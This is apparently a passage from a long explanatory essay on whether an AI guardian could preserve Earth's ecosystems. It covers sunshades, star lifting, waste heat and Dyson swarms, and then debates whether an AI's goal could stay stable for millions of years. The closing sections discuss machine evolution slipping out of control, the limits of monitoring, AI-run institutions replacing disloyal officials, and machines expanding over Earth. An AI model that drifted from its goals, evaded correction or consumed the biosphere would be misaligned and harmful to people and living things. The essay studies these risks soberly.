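Star lifting, the removal of gas from the Sun, would offset the Sun's brightening, because a lighter star has less pressure in its core and burns more slowly. Scoggins and Kipping (2022) estimate in *Lazarus Stars* that the guardian would have to remove about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, or 2 percent of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. If the gas stayed inside Earth's orbit, this would take 0.03 percent of the Sun's power and add ten billion years to the Sun's stable, hydrogen-burning life. If an artificial wind blew the gas out of the solar system, it would take about 3 percent and add six billion years. In that case, Earth's orbit would widen as the Sun's gravity weakened, so the guardian would not have to dim the Sun as much.

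Harry proposes removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year from the Sun and credits that rate to Scoggins and Kipping, whose own figure is lower. A Dyson swarm of mirrors close to the Sun would focus about 1 percent of its output onto a small patch of its surface, heating the gas until it escaped. The mirrors would take 0.7 percent of Mercury's mass. Lifting the gas at this rate needs at least 0.08 percent of the Sun's output, by the formula Scoggins and Kipping use, so 1 percent allows for a good deal of waste. That 1 percent is about 20 million times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The swarm's effect on Earth's own light and heat is a separate problem.

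The two studies disagree about how much time this adds. In Harry's simulation, the hydrogen-burning phase ends 5.1 billion years from now instead of 4.7, a gain of only 0.4 billion, although Earth stays in the zone where liquid water can exist until 9.2 billion years from now instead of 1.7. The starting assumptions probably explain much of the gap between the studies. Harry starts from the present Sun, whose core has already used much of its hydrogen. Scoggins and Kipping treat the lightened Sun as if it had always been a smaller star, and they acknowledge that this ignores the difference in the core. Harry's figure for the end of hydrogen burning is therefore safer.

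If star lifting stopped, the Sun would resume brightening, but only over millions of years. The mirrors are more fragile. One collision can produce fragments that cause others, and Harry concedes that a swarm may be impossible to maintain for long at this scale. In the version of star lifting that keeps the gas inside Earth's orbit, the guardian would also have to find a stable place for a Jupiter's worth of gas every 95 million years or so.

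### Sunlight from Jupiter

Harry's most ambitious plan would make Earth independent of the Sun. A shade would block the Sun completely, and fusion reactors floating in Jupiter's atmosphere would power lasers that beamed 173,000 terawatts of artificial sunlight to Earth, as much as it receives from the Sun today. Relay stations would keep the beam on target, and reflectors orbiting Earth could eventually reproduce day, night and the seasons. Harry calculates that the gas giants hold enough helium and hydrogen to run the system for 9.1 quadrillion years. Harry says the reactors would burn 300 kilograms of fuel a second, but the paper's energy figures imply about 1,300. The lifetime estimate does not depend on the mistaken rate.

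The reactor is a bigger problem. It would have to fuse three helium nuclei into carbon at about 100 million degrees, as old stars do in cores at least ten thousand times denser than water. At the pressure Harry relies on, gas that hot would be about two hundred times less dense than air. The reaction would be far too slow at that density, because three nuclei must come together almost at once. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, is much easier to fuse, and Taube and Seifritz proposed it for their artificial sunlight. Jupiter has enough deuterium to light Earth for roughly a trillion years.

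Harry's full-size shade also depends on carbyne, a chain of carbon atoms that nobody can make in bulk. To survive the red giant phase, the shade would need a radius of 350,000 kilometres and a carbyne tether of 6 × 10¹⁸ kilograms to hold it in place. Harry uses carbyne's theoretical strength at −196 °C, but the tether would hang on the sunlit side of the shade, facing a star more than 2,000 times as bright as today's Sun. If the shade failed during this phase, Harry expects the biosphere to die within hours. If the artificial light failed instead, photosynthesis would stop at once and the planet would begin to freeze. Harry plans for spare shades and relays, but assumes that engineers can maintain the system over very long periods.

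### What physics allows

A thin shade would obey ordinary mechanics, use very little of the Moon's material and need no new source of energy. Gravity would also move Earth in the way Korycansky and colleagues describe. A superintelligence could therefore probably keep Earth cool enough for forests until the Sun leaves its stable phase in about five billion years, if something keeps repairing the equipment. Whether anyone would keep up the repairs for that long depends on goals and institutions. Surviving the red giant is much more doubtful. The energy exists, but nobody has shown that a shade or an escape to a distant orbit would work in practice.

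All of these plans preserve suitable light and warmth, which every ecosystem needs, but that isn't enough to keep any particular ecosystem alive. Even if shading held Earth at 15 °C, sugar cane plantations could still replace the existing ecosystems on land.

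## Can a civilisation use the Sun's energy and leave Earth livable?

A guardian has hundreds of millions of years to respond to the brightening Sun, but growing industry could overheat Earth within centuries. Nearly all the energy people use turns into waste heat, which the planet must radiate into space, so even a power station that released no carbon dioxide would warm Earth a little.

### The heat of industry

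Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, while Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) puts today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts of extra heating from the greenhouse gases people have added. Waste heat is a very small part of present global warming and will matter only if energy use keeps growing.

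If energy use grows by a fraction *a* each year, energy use takes ln *N* / ln(1 + *a*) years to grow *N*-fold. Waste heat would equal 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs once energy use was 60 times today's. At 1 percent growth a year, that would take about 410 years, and waste heat would equal all the absorbed sunlight after about 870. An economy in which robots built factories that made more robots might grow much faster. At 30 percent growth a year, waste heat would reach those two levels after 16 and 33 years.

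Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming by balancing the heat Earth gains against the heat it radiates, which rises with the fourth power of temperature. If *F* is the absorbed sunlight and *Q* the waste heat, both per square metre, then

Δ*T*/*T*₀ = (1 + *Q*/*F*)^(1/4) − 1

where *T*₀ is the present average temperature, 288 kelvin (15 °C), and Δ*T* is the warming. They use two danger points. A rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide, according to models that include the ways species depend on one another. At about 42 °C, so much water vapour would rise high into the atmosphere that Earth could lose its oceans.

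| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 °C | 410 | 210 | 16 |
| 9% | 6 °C | 630 | 320 | 24 |
| 72% | 42 °C | 840 | 420 | 32 |
| 100% | 54 °C | 870 | 440 | 33 |

The first row corresponds to 2.4 watts per square metre, slightly less than today's greenhouse heating, which has already warmed Earth by more than a degree. The real warming would probably be greater than the formula gives, because it ignores feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. But the dates depend only weakly on such details. Cutting waste heat by 90 percent would delay them by 230 years at 1 percent growth and only nine years at 30 percent.

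Most of the sunlight that solar panels on the ground catch would have heated Earth anyway, so they add heat only by absorbing light that Earth would otherwise have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, perfectly black and efficient panels would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of power. Panels that turned a quarter of the light into electricity would add 1.2 watts, still less than the roughly three watts from a nuclear power station. These figures assume that the panels replace a surface as reflective as the planet as a whole. Panels add much more heat on bright desert than on dark forest, so some of the sites where they would warm Earth least are among those where they would harm wildlife most.

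Solar power on Earth is also limited. Even perfect panels covering the whole planet would supply only about 173,000 terawatts and would leave no light for plants. A civilisation facing this limit can stop growing, cool Earth by blocking some sunlight, or move its industry into space. Blocking sunlight offsets the heat from energy use but leaves less light for plants, and if energy use grew exponentially, the shade would soon have to block nearly all sunlight. Only moving industry into space allows energy use to grow much further while Earth stays as it is.

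### How to build a Dyson swarm

In *Search for artificial stellar sources of infrared radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an industrial species might come to occupy an artificial biosphere completely surrounding its star. He later explained that he meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits, and that the solid shell many readers pictured was mechanically impossible (Wright 2020). The star would exert no overall pull on a shell around it, so nothing would keep the shell centred, and it would tend to buckle. A Dyson swarm avoids both problems and can start with a few objects.

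*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes building a Dyson swarm out of Mercury to power the launch of probes to every reachable galaxy, which it concludes would take about six hours of the Sun's output. Mercury is close to the Sun, rich in metal and small enough for machines to lift material off it with fairly little energy. Half the planet's mass would become mirrors that orbit at roughly Mercury's present distance and focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. Spread over a sphere of that radius, the material would come to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

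Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days to dismantle, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. They assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power and that a tenth of that power lifts material into space, at nine million joules per kilogram. The first panels could then lift about 33 kilograms a second, enough for some 130 square kilometres of new collectors a year. Each batch takes five years to process and place in orbit, then sends power back to Mercury to lift more. Most of the mass would leave in the last four years.

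The last batch would need five years of processing, so the swarm would be complete after about 36 years. When mining ended, collectors would cover only about 1 percent of the sphere around the Sun. If nobody had planned for Earth, its sunlight would fall from nearly normal to nothing in about five years.

Heat is a problem for this schedule. The remaining nine tenths of the power goes into processing material or is lost to inefficiency. If it all became heat on Mercury, the planet's surface would have to average about 13,000 °C over the last four years to radiate it away, which is more than twice as hot as the surface of the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the core but do not calculate how hot the surface would get. They also suggest that the mirrors could be films a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts, which might need as little as a thousandth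 of the material. Even then, the surface would reach around 2,000 °C unless engineers did most of the processing elsewhere. The figure of thirty-one years is therefore more useful as an illustration of exponential growth than as a schedule, but a swarm that took several centuries to build would pose the same danger to Earth.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

Earth catches very little of the Sun's output. Seen from the Sun, it is a disc 6,371 kilometres in radius at a distance of 150 million kilometres, and it receives

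π(6,371)² / 4π(149,600,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the total, or about one part in 2.2 billion. No arrangement that keeps Earth's natural sunlight can cost less than this.

The simplest estimate of the gap a swarm would need treats the Sun as a point. At Mercury's distance, the sunlight that reaches Earth would then pass through a hole about 2,500 kilometres in radius. The hole takes up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere around the Sun, the same as the fraction of sunlight that Earth intercepts. As Earth moves round its orbit, the hole sweeps out a band covering about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere. On this estimate, the swarm would lose almost no energy through a gap that follows Earth, and very little even if the whole band stayed open.

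But the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and light reaches Earth from every part of its face. Through a hole 2,500 kilometres in radius, someone on Earth would see only a speck of the Sun and receive about a thirty-thousandth of normal sunlight. To keep the whole Sun in view from everywhere on Earth's day side, the swarm must leave clear a cone that is as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other. Mercury's average distance from the Sun is 0.387 of Earth's, so the radius of the cone there is

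696,000 − 0.387 × (696,000 − 6,371) ≈ 430,000 km.

A gap of that size takes up about one part in 73,000 of the sphere if it moves with Earth, while a permanent band takes up about 0.7 percent. The moving gap lets out some 30,000 times as much sunlight as the theoretical minimum and the band about 16 million times as much, but both leave more than 99 percent of the Sun's output for other uses. Many corals use moonlight to time their spawning, and a gap wide enough to light the Moon throughout its orbit would be about 1.8 times as large.

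Keeping a permanent band empty would also be difficult. Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane through the Sun, so a collector on an orbit tilted from Earth's crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice on each circuit. To stay out of the band, a collector would have to hover on the pressure of sunlight, which works only for material thousands of times lighter than the half-millimetre sheet. It would be easier to let the collectors cross and turn each one edge-on as it does. With a moving gap, a typical collector would have to turn edge-on for a few hours about once every thirty years.

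The gap takes up more of the sphere when the swarm is closer to the Sun. At a tenth of Earth's distance, the moving gap takes up 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ of the sphere and the permanent band about 4 percent. One reason to build that close is that the best use of a given mass is generally a small, hot swarm near the star, as Wright (2023) finds in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*.

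### Collisions

A gap in the swarm stays open only if the collectors keep steering. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki, 2025) calculates how long a swarm would last if its guidance failed and its orbits became random. A typical collector would be hit after roughly its orbital period divided by the product of 2π and the fraction of the sky that the swarm covers. For a complete swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, that is about two months. Fragments from each collision would then hit other collectors, and this cascade could grind the swarm down within days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) also concludes that a full swarm with random orbits would destroy itself immediately.

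Builders would arrange the collectors' orbits so that they did not cross, but Lacki notes that the planets' gravity can make the orbits cross within millions of years, and that sunlight also pushes collectors off course. Keeping the collectors in their orbits for a billion years would require steering them the whole time.

If the guidance failed, Earth would probably lose its sunlight. Iron ground into grains a thousandth of a millimetre in radius blocks several hundred times as much light as the same iron in half-millimetre sheets, and a dust cloud would have no gap to let light through. Sunlight would eventually push much of the dust away, but plants would be in the dark until then. A failed sunshade would be less dangerous because it would let in only somewhat more sunlight.

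If even 1 percent of the collectors in a complete swarm stopped responding and drifted at random across the gap left for Earth's sunlight, Earth would lose about 1 percent of that sunlight. The guardian would have to find and remove failed collectors for as long as the swarm existed.

### Why a gap is not enough

A swarm of collectors that runs computers or factories eventually turns all its power into heat, and Wright points out that it must then radiate as much energy as it absorbs. To a distant astronomer, a complete swarm would be as bright as the star inside it, but the light would be infrared. Seen from Earth, a swarm at Mercury's distance would be a warm disc about 45 degrees across, with the Sun shining through a hole in the middle.

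Averaged over Earth's surface, sunlight supplies about 340 watts per square metre. Earth reflects 30 percent of this and absorbs the rest, about 240 watts. A complete swarm that radiated evenly in all directions would send Earth another 340 watts per square metre as infrared, and Earth would absorb nearly all of it. Together with the sunlight from the gap, Earth would absorb about 580 watts per square metre, 2.4 times what it absorbs now. The formula used for waste heat gives an average temperature of about 86 °C.

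That temperature is only a rough guide, because the air would absorb some of the infrared high up, where heat escapes to space more easily. But Dyson's paper notes that Earth's atmosphere is transparent to wavelengths from 8 to 12 microns. A swarm at Mercury's distance would glow at about 360 °C and give off roughly a fifth of its heat in that band. Under clear skies, about 68 watts per square metre would reach the ground directly, roughly 25 times today's greenhouse heating.

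If the swarm had no gap, Earth would be dark, though it might not freeze, because the swarm's infrared alone could keep an airless black planet at about 5 °C. Plants can't photosynthesise with such long wavelengths, so most ecosystems would still collapse. A guardian has to send Earth sunlight and keep the swarm's heat away from it.

### Keeping the heat away from Earth

One way is to steer the collectors' waste heat away from Earth. They could radiate it mainly to the north and south of the plane in which the planets orbit, and keep a shiny, insulated side towards Earth. To keep the added heat below 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, no more than about 1/140 of the infrared that would otherwise reach Earth could get through. Layers of foil already insulate spacecraft about that well. The loss of power could be small because Earth takes up so little of the sky, but billions of collectors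 would have to keep the right side turned towards a moving planet. If they lost their orientation but stayed in orbit, Earth would overheat because it would receive their infrared on top of its normal sunlight.

Alternatively, a ring of mirrors near L1, where a sunshade would sit, might reflect the infrared and let sunlight through the hole. Its radius would need to be about 640,000 kilometres, nearly the Sun's. The ring's area would be only 0.003 percent of the swarm's, but mirrors that far from L1 would need constant propulsion.

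A partial swarm avoids most of this. If it covered 0.7 percent of the sphere and left a gap for Earth, its infrared would add only about 1 percent to the heat Earth absorbs, even if nobody steered it. The infrared from a star-lifting swarm that handled 1 percent of the Sun's output could warm Earth by about 1 °C. With the one-third efficiency that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the 0.7 percent swarm would supply about 45 billion times humanity's present energy use, though more than 99 percent of the Sun's output would go unused.

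A partial swarm could also do without a gap, because the sunlight it blocked would offset about 70 percent of the heat it added. A swarm covering 10 percent of the sphere would block 24 watts per square metre of Earth's sunlight and add 34 of infrared, warming Earth by about 3 °C. The guardian could cancel this warming by blocking slightly more sunlight. The climate might then stay close to today's, but plants would get up to 14 percent less light.

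A swarm could also orbit farther out than Earth, where it would never block the Sun. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) compares swarms of solar panels at different distances and concludes that only one beyond Earth's orbit could let life on Earth persist while keeping the panels cool enough to work well. Closer in, the panels either get too hot or take too much of Earth's light. But a complete swarm outside Earth's orbit would trap heat, warming the planet by 140 °C according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

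Peters therefore proposes a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. pv magazine reports that it would cover 22 percent of the sphere at that distance, with a black outer side to help cool the panels. It would generate 15.6 × 10²⁴ watts, or 4 percent of the Sun's output, and warm Earth by less than 3 °C. Humanity could survive that warming, but the forecasts for coral reefs suggest that some ecosystems probably would not, so Earth would need a sunshade as well. The civilisation would also have to use nearly all the power elsewhere, because using one part in 130 million of it on Earth would produce as much waste heat as all the sunlight Earth absorbs.

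The outer swarm needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors have a similar mass and would deliver about eight times as much power, but the outer swarm's infrared would be easier to manage. Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, proposes a much smaller array of 5.5 billion satellites in orbit around Mars. It could match the world's 2019 energy use within fifty years of the start of construction and would never come between Earth and the Sun.

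For a swarm at Mercury's distance, preserving Earth could therefore cost anything from about one part in 73,000 of the Sun's output to nearly all of it, depending on how well engineers can steer collectors and their heat. Even the lower figure is far above a billionth, but Redwood Research's estimate of less than a billionth can still hold, because it counts everything AIs could eventually reach, including resources beyond the solar system. The Milky Way alone has about 250 billion stars, so a civilisation that could reach them all could give up the Sun entirely and stay within the estimate. For a civilisation confined to the solar system, the engineering matters much more. (Whether an AI would pay even the smallest price unasked is another question.)

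### Before industry leaves Earth

Ecosystems could suffer badly before anyone builds a swarm, because industry would probably grow on Earth first. If energy use rose by 30 percent a year from today's 20 terawatts, fresh water could run short first. Evaporating water removes about 2.4 million joules per kilogram, so cooling power plants and data centres this way takes about 13 cubic kilometres of water a year for each terawatt of heat. After ten years, energy use would be around 300 terawatts, and cooling all of it by evaporation would take about 4,000 cubic kilometres a year, roughly what people now withdraw for all purposes. Operators could cool with seawater or air instead, but that would warm coasts or cities.

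Land would be the next limit if the power came from the Sun. Panels that average 50 watts per square metre would have to cover about 400,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of California, to supply today's energy use. If energy use grew 30 percent a year, they would cover a tenth of all land after 14 years, nearly as much as the world's crops do now, and all of it after 23. By the rule of thumb for extinction debt, losing a tenth of every habitat would eventually eliminate about 3 percent of its species. The loss could be far worse if the panels covered places with many species found nowhere else.

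Nuclear fusion would need much less land, so industry could grow until heat became the limit. Waste heat would reach 1 percent of absorbed sunlight after 16 years and cause 6 °C of warming after 24. If energy use doubled every year, waste heat would reach 1 percent in six years. Ecosystems would have almost no time to adapt at that speed, and a government that needed ten years to agree on a limit would act too late.

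A civilisation can build a swarm without first reaching any of these limits. Armstrong and Sandberg's design starts with a square kilometre of panels and the machinery to expand it, and everything after that comes from Mercury. Under their assumptions the swarm grows about 2.6-fold each year, so starting with a tenth of a square kilometre would delay completion by only about two and a half years.

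Delaying large-scale use of the Sun's energy seems to waste little of it. Waiting a century to survey ecosystems and move heavy industry off the planet would waste one part in 50 million of the Sun's output over its remaining five billion stable years. Leaving Earth its natural sunlight for that whole period would take about as much energy as a 2.3-year delay would waste. A delay would also put some distant galaxies out of reach, and people who needed the energy now would lose much more than these small fractions. But a century's delay would not reduce the Sun's later output, whereas any species that died out during a rushed start would be lost permanently.

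Waiting would set a civilisation back more if it had rivals. If two powers followed the same plan and one started a year later, it would have less than half as many collectors as the other until material ran short. Each would therefore have a reason to hurry, even if both wanted to spare Earth. They could reduce the damage by agreeing to limit industry on Earth but not growth in space, since a limit on Earth would barely slow the building of a swarm from Mercury's material.

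## Could a goal of preserving life hold for millions of years?

If two rival powers agreed to keep heavy industry off Earth, they would have to honour the agreement for longer than any human institution has lasted. A guardian would likewise have to keep its goal of preserving Earth's ecosystems for as long as they needed its sunshade.

The history of human institutions gives little reason to expect a goal to last millions of years. The Aztec empire lasted about a century, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stop Egyptians worshipping every god but one, but after his death they gradually returned to the old gods and demolished many of his monuments. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) discusses these cases and argues that AI could remove most of the causes of such failures. An AI need not grow old, so it would have no successor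 to undo its work, and it could replace disloyal soldiers and officials with machines that shared its goal. The paper concludes that institutions run by AI could pursue a wide variety of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen think that evolution among the machines would defeat any such plan. Both sides consider an AI that starts with the right goal, though giving it that goal may be hard, and neither addresses whether anyone should fix a goal for so long.

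### Evolution among machines

Their theory, substrate-needs convergence, concerns machines that learn, repair themselves and build their own replacements without help from people or other living things. Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets it out in nine steps, which amount to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Machines need conditions that are hostile to life. Making silicon chips, for example, takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill people.
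2. Machines that maintain themselves will vary. They learn from new inputs, replace worn parts and connect old parts in new ways, and no intelligence can foresee all the results.
3. Some variants will happen to act in ways that keep them running or get more of them built. These variants will become more common, whether or not anyone intended it.
4. Preventing this indefinitely takes more control than any system can have.

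The conclusion is that even an AI that starts by protecting life will gradually turn into one that expands and eventually makes Earth uninhabitable for living things. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, Landry calls this an ecological hazard that would permanently end all life on the planet. Ellen's essay on the control problem reports Landry's estimate that this would take less than 500 years. Ellen gives reasons why it could happen that fast, such as machines being able to reuse existing factories and software, but no calculation.

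An AI guardian could come to harm living things without deciding to and without any change in its stored goal. Suppose it uses a million robots to maintain sea walls, and one batch sheds traces of copper, which poison the algae that would otherwise clog the robots' joints. Those robots break down less often. The guardian orders more of whichever design lasts longest, so after many rounds of replacement most of its robots poison algae.

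One might object that the same reasoning would prove that people must destroy the biosphere, since they also vary, compete and fail to foresee the results of their actions. Petillo answers in *Lenses of Control* (2024) that people need the biosphere to survive, which makes them hold back when they damage it too badly, whereas machines would not need it. This difference is real, but it helps only the species that people notice they need, and it did not save the dodo from extinction.

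### Copying a goal exactly

A scribe who copies a manuscript makes mistakes, and the next scribe copies them. A digital file consists of separate symbols, so a computer can compare several copies, find one that differs and restore it exactly. Suppose the guardian keeps 11 copies of its goal. Each has a 1 percent chance of going wrong in any year, independently of the others, and at the end of the year the guardian overwrites all 11 with the majority version. It can lose the goal only if at least six copies go wrong in the same year. The chance of that is

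Σ (from *k* = 6 to 11) of C(11, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(11 − *k*) ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of 11. Nearly all of the total comes from the case of exactly six errors. There are 462 ways to choose the six, and any particular six go wrong together about once in a trillion years.

At that rate, the guardian would have a 0.04 percent chance of losing the goal over a million years and a 36 percent chance over a billion years. Each extra pair of copies makes failure about 27 times less likely, so with 21 copies the chance over a billion years falls to roughly 3 in 100 million. An error rate of 1 percent a year is also very high for stored data that a computer could check every minute.

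The same method protects calculations. The guardian can break a calculation into steps, run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. Finnveden and colleagues explain that keeping the overall risk of error constant then takes only about *w* log *w* operations for a calculation of *w* steps, so even enormous calculations remain feasible.

A perfectly preserved sentence can still be ambiguous, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that arose after their deaths. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest storing whole minds, either AIs that have studied the goal at length or digital copies of human brains, and starting them afresh for each hard case. After 300,000 years, for example, a fish on the Great Barrier Reef might have evolved so much that the guardian was unsure whether it was still the species it had promised to preserve. The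 guardian could start several copies of the original mind, give each the facts in a different order, and see whether they agreed.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that storage is the easy part. Error correction protects data from damage, but it does not stop an AI from changing its goals because of something it has correctly learned. People's values seem mixed up with their habits and beliefs, and if the same is true of AIs, new experience could change their goals. The guardian could limit this by often resetting its AIs to an earlier state, having less experienced copies supervise the others, and testing them in simulated emergencies. If an argument kept corrupting its AIs, the guardian could refuse to consider that argument. As a last resort, it could halt technological progress.

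They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but they admit they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society that doesn't mind stagnating could last that long without learning much.

A superintelligence protecting the biosphere could accept a good deal of stagnation. Once it knew how to build a sunshade and deflect asteroids, it would have little need for new physics. But it would have to keep learning about living things, because new species and diseases would keep appearing.

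### Errors that every copy shares

The figure of 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ is correct only if the copies fail independently. If one error in ten thousand had a cause that affected all 11 copies at once, the chance of losing every copy would be one in a million each year, more than 2,000 times the original figure. Over a million years the goal would probably be lost, and adding more copies would not help.

Finnveden and colleagues think it is fair to assume that small hardware faults affect each copy independently, but not that larger accidents do, since a meteor that hits a computer destroys everything stored in it. They would therefore spread the copies around the world and eventually through space. This protects against meteors, earthquakes and fires, but not against a mistaken belief that all the copies share.

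The best objection from Landry's side comes from Ellen, who agrees that engineers can correct stored bits very reliably but thinks that the dangerous errors lie in what machines do to their surroundings. For example, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants, and researchers did not warn until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. A guardian with the chemistry of 1930 and a perfectly preserved goal of protecting life would have approved chlorofluorocarbons, with all 11 copies voting the same way.

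Scientists found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed two years later to cut production of the chemicals responsible, and the layer is now slowly recovering. People were able to correct damage they had failed to foresee. A shared mistake would end the biosphere only if the guardian missed it until it was too late to reverse.

A participant in the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* cites a Boeing accident to argue that such failures are unavoidable. In January 2024 a door-sized panel blew off a 737 Max in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts, even though two fatal crashes had already brought the aircraft under extra scrutiny. The participant concludes that control fails wherever nobody thought to look. The accident shows that errors will happen, but it is much weaker evidence that they must build up. One aircraft losing a panel doesn't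 cause others to lose theirs, and airlines grounded similar planes and inspected them within days.

Petillo has a more general reason for expecting them to build up. In a gas, the random movements of the molecules average out, so an engineer can predict the pressure without tracking each one. But when three bodies orbit one another, small errors in a forecast of their paths grow until the forecast is useless. Petillo suspects that the world an AI would have to manage is more like the three bodies.

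Engineers can steer a system even when they can't predict its distant future. A spacecraft near L1, the point where a sunshade might sit, is an example of the three-body problem, and any small displacement there tends to grow. The SOHO solar observatory has stayed near L1 for more than 25 years because controllers detect its drift while it is small and have enough fuel to reverse it with occasional thruster firings. A superintelligence would likewise need early detection and the means of reversal for every effect that could kill the biosphere, including effects it had not foreseen.

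Landry also argues from Rice's theorem. According to the theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible computer program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. No general test for safe AI can therefore exist. Landry compares the problem to trying to determine whether a message from aliens is safe before reading it. But the guardian doesn't need to judge every possible program. It could run only the programs it had verified and reject the rest, even if some were harmless. Individual programs can be easy to verify. For example, a program that counts to ten will clearly stop, even though no test can correctly decide for every program whether it will stop. It is an open question whether an AI clever enough to look after a biosphere could be simple enough to verify, and Rice's theorem doesn't settle it.

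### Does selection need machines that breed freely?

Natural selection could act on a guardian's robots even if the guardian decided how many to build and to which design, as the robots that poison algae show. Selection needs differences that pass from one generation to the next and affect how many copies get made. A guardian that keeps reordering its most durable robots meets both conditions. Dog breeders control which dogs mate, but they still produced pugs that struggle to breathe, because they chose flat faces and gave too little attention to the dogs' airways.

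Control over copying does give the guardian a way to fight back. Suppose that a harmful variant gets itself copied at a rate 1 + *s* times that of the standard design in each generation, and that the guardian finds and removes a fraction *d* of the variants each time. The variant becomes rarer if

(1 + *s*)(1 − *d*) < 1

which means that *d* must be greater than *s*/(1 + *s*). If the variant has a 10 percent advantage, the guardian needs to remove just over 9 percent of them per generation. Even if the advantage is 100 percent, removing slightly more than half is enough. The guardian therefore doesn't need perfect detection to stop a variant from spreading.

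Ellen argues that *d* will be zero for the variants that matter, because a check removes the harmful variants it can detect and leaves the others to multiply, as an antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria. This is a serious point about hidden changes in software or hardware. But a variant that threatens the biosphere must eventually affect it, and the guardian can watch the biosphere as well as the machines. If algae die wherever one design of robot works, the guardian can withdraw the whole design without knowing which part is at fault.

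The sensors and the AIs that read them are machines too, and selection could act on them. Petillo worries most about variants that change the control system itself. Independent sets of sensors, built to different designs and checked against one another, would make such changes less likely, but they would still miss some of the same things the guardian misses.

### Would the machines leave Earth alone?

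Machines don't seem to need conditions hostile to life. The heat and poisons of chip-making stay inside sealed equipment, and thousands of people work in the buildings around it. Finished chips run in people's pockets. Ellen stresses that hardware can survive a much wider range of temperatures than people can, but being able to survive on a boiling planet doesn't mean a machine needs one. The remaining concern is that machines could do without a living Earth and might have uses for its land, water and energy.

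Mitchell Porter, who debated the theory with Ellen in online comments, points out that machines could also use the rest of the solar system. Much of it would suit them better than Earth. On Earth, water and oxygen corrode metal, and clouds and night interrupt solar power. Mercury has plenty of metal and much stronger sunlight. Earth's advantages are its rich ores, air and water that carry heat away, and its existing factories.

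Ellen replies that expecting the machines to leave for space is like expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island, because a population does not make such a choice. Some machines might leave, but those that stayed and used Earth would keep multiplying there. *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian*, another essay in Petillo's series, adds that an AI in charge of many factories could develop every profitable site, so better sites elsewhere would not protect Earth. Ellen and Petillo are right that a preference for space is not enough. Something would also have to keep the remaining machines off Earth.

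Porter thinks a culture could keep such a goal for millions of years, and gives the example of India's cattle. People could eat them, but the Hindu majority has never accepted this, which suggests to Porter that a more intelligent species can restrain itself collectively. Ellen replies that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, that cows and people need almost the same environment, and that people benefit from keeping cows because they drink the milk. Some Indians, Ellen adds, slaughter or export cattle anyway. Ellen also argues that people stop growing at adult size, whereas machines that fed on the biosphere could keep expanding, so almost all of the machines would have to restrain themselves.

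Most of these differences are real, and the cattle example can't show that restraint would last for a million years, but it does show that a custom can survive even when some people profit by breaking it. The danger depends on how far a violation can spread before someone stops it. Killing a cow in secret doesn't create more cow-killers, but a factory that copies itself can spread across a forest, so the guardian would have to find nearly every such factory while it was small. That requires good policing, which is easier to arrange than making everyone virtuous.

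Porter also asked why people can toilet-train a child but could not teach a civilisation of machines to stay off Earth. Ellen answered that a child depends on its parents and can make only a local mess. Porter took such answers as reasons to think building these machines would be unwise, but they did not show that making them safe was logically impossible.

### What has been proved

The impossibility claim depends on the premise about control. If a guardian can correct harmful changes as fast as they arise, life can survive even if machines vary, compete and don't need it. Petillo and several participants in the discussion agree that the main dispute is whether a guardian can correct changes that quickly.

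Petillo argues only that the premise is plausible and leaves the proof to others. When a reader asked where to find the proof, Ellen replied that people would first need to spend time understanding the overall argument. Ellen has said elsewhere that Landry's reasoning uses formal notation but is not a mathematical proof. In *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the plan to dismantle Mercury, says that a rigorous analysis needs a simplified model and suggests one based on how thoroughly a computation mixes up its inputs. A *Limits to Control Workshop* in June 2025 aimed to formalise the subject, and its reading list listed a paper on the limits of control by Sandberg and two colleagues as forthcoming. The premise is therefore a conjecture with some supporting arguments, although *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to Petillo's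 series, presents the theory's conclusion as an impossibility in principle.

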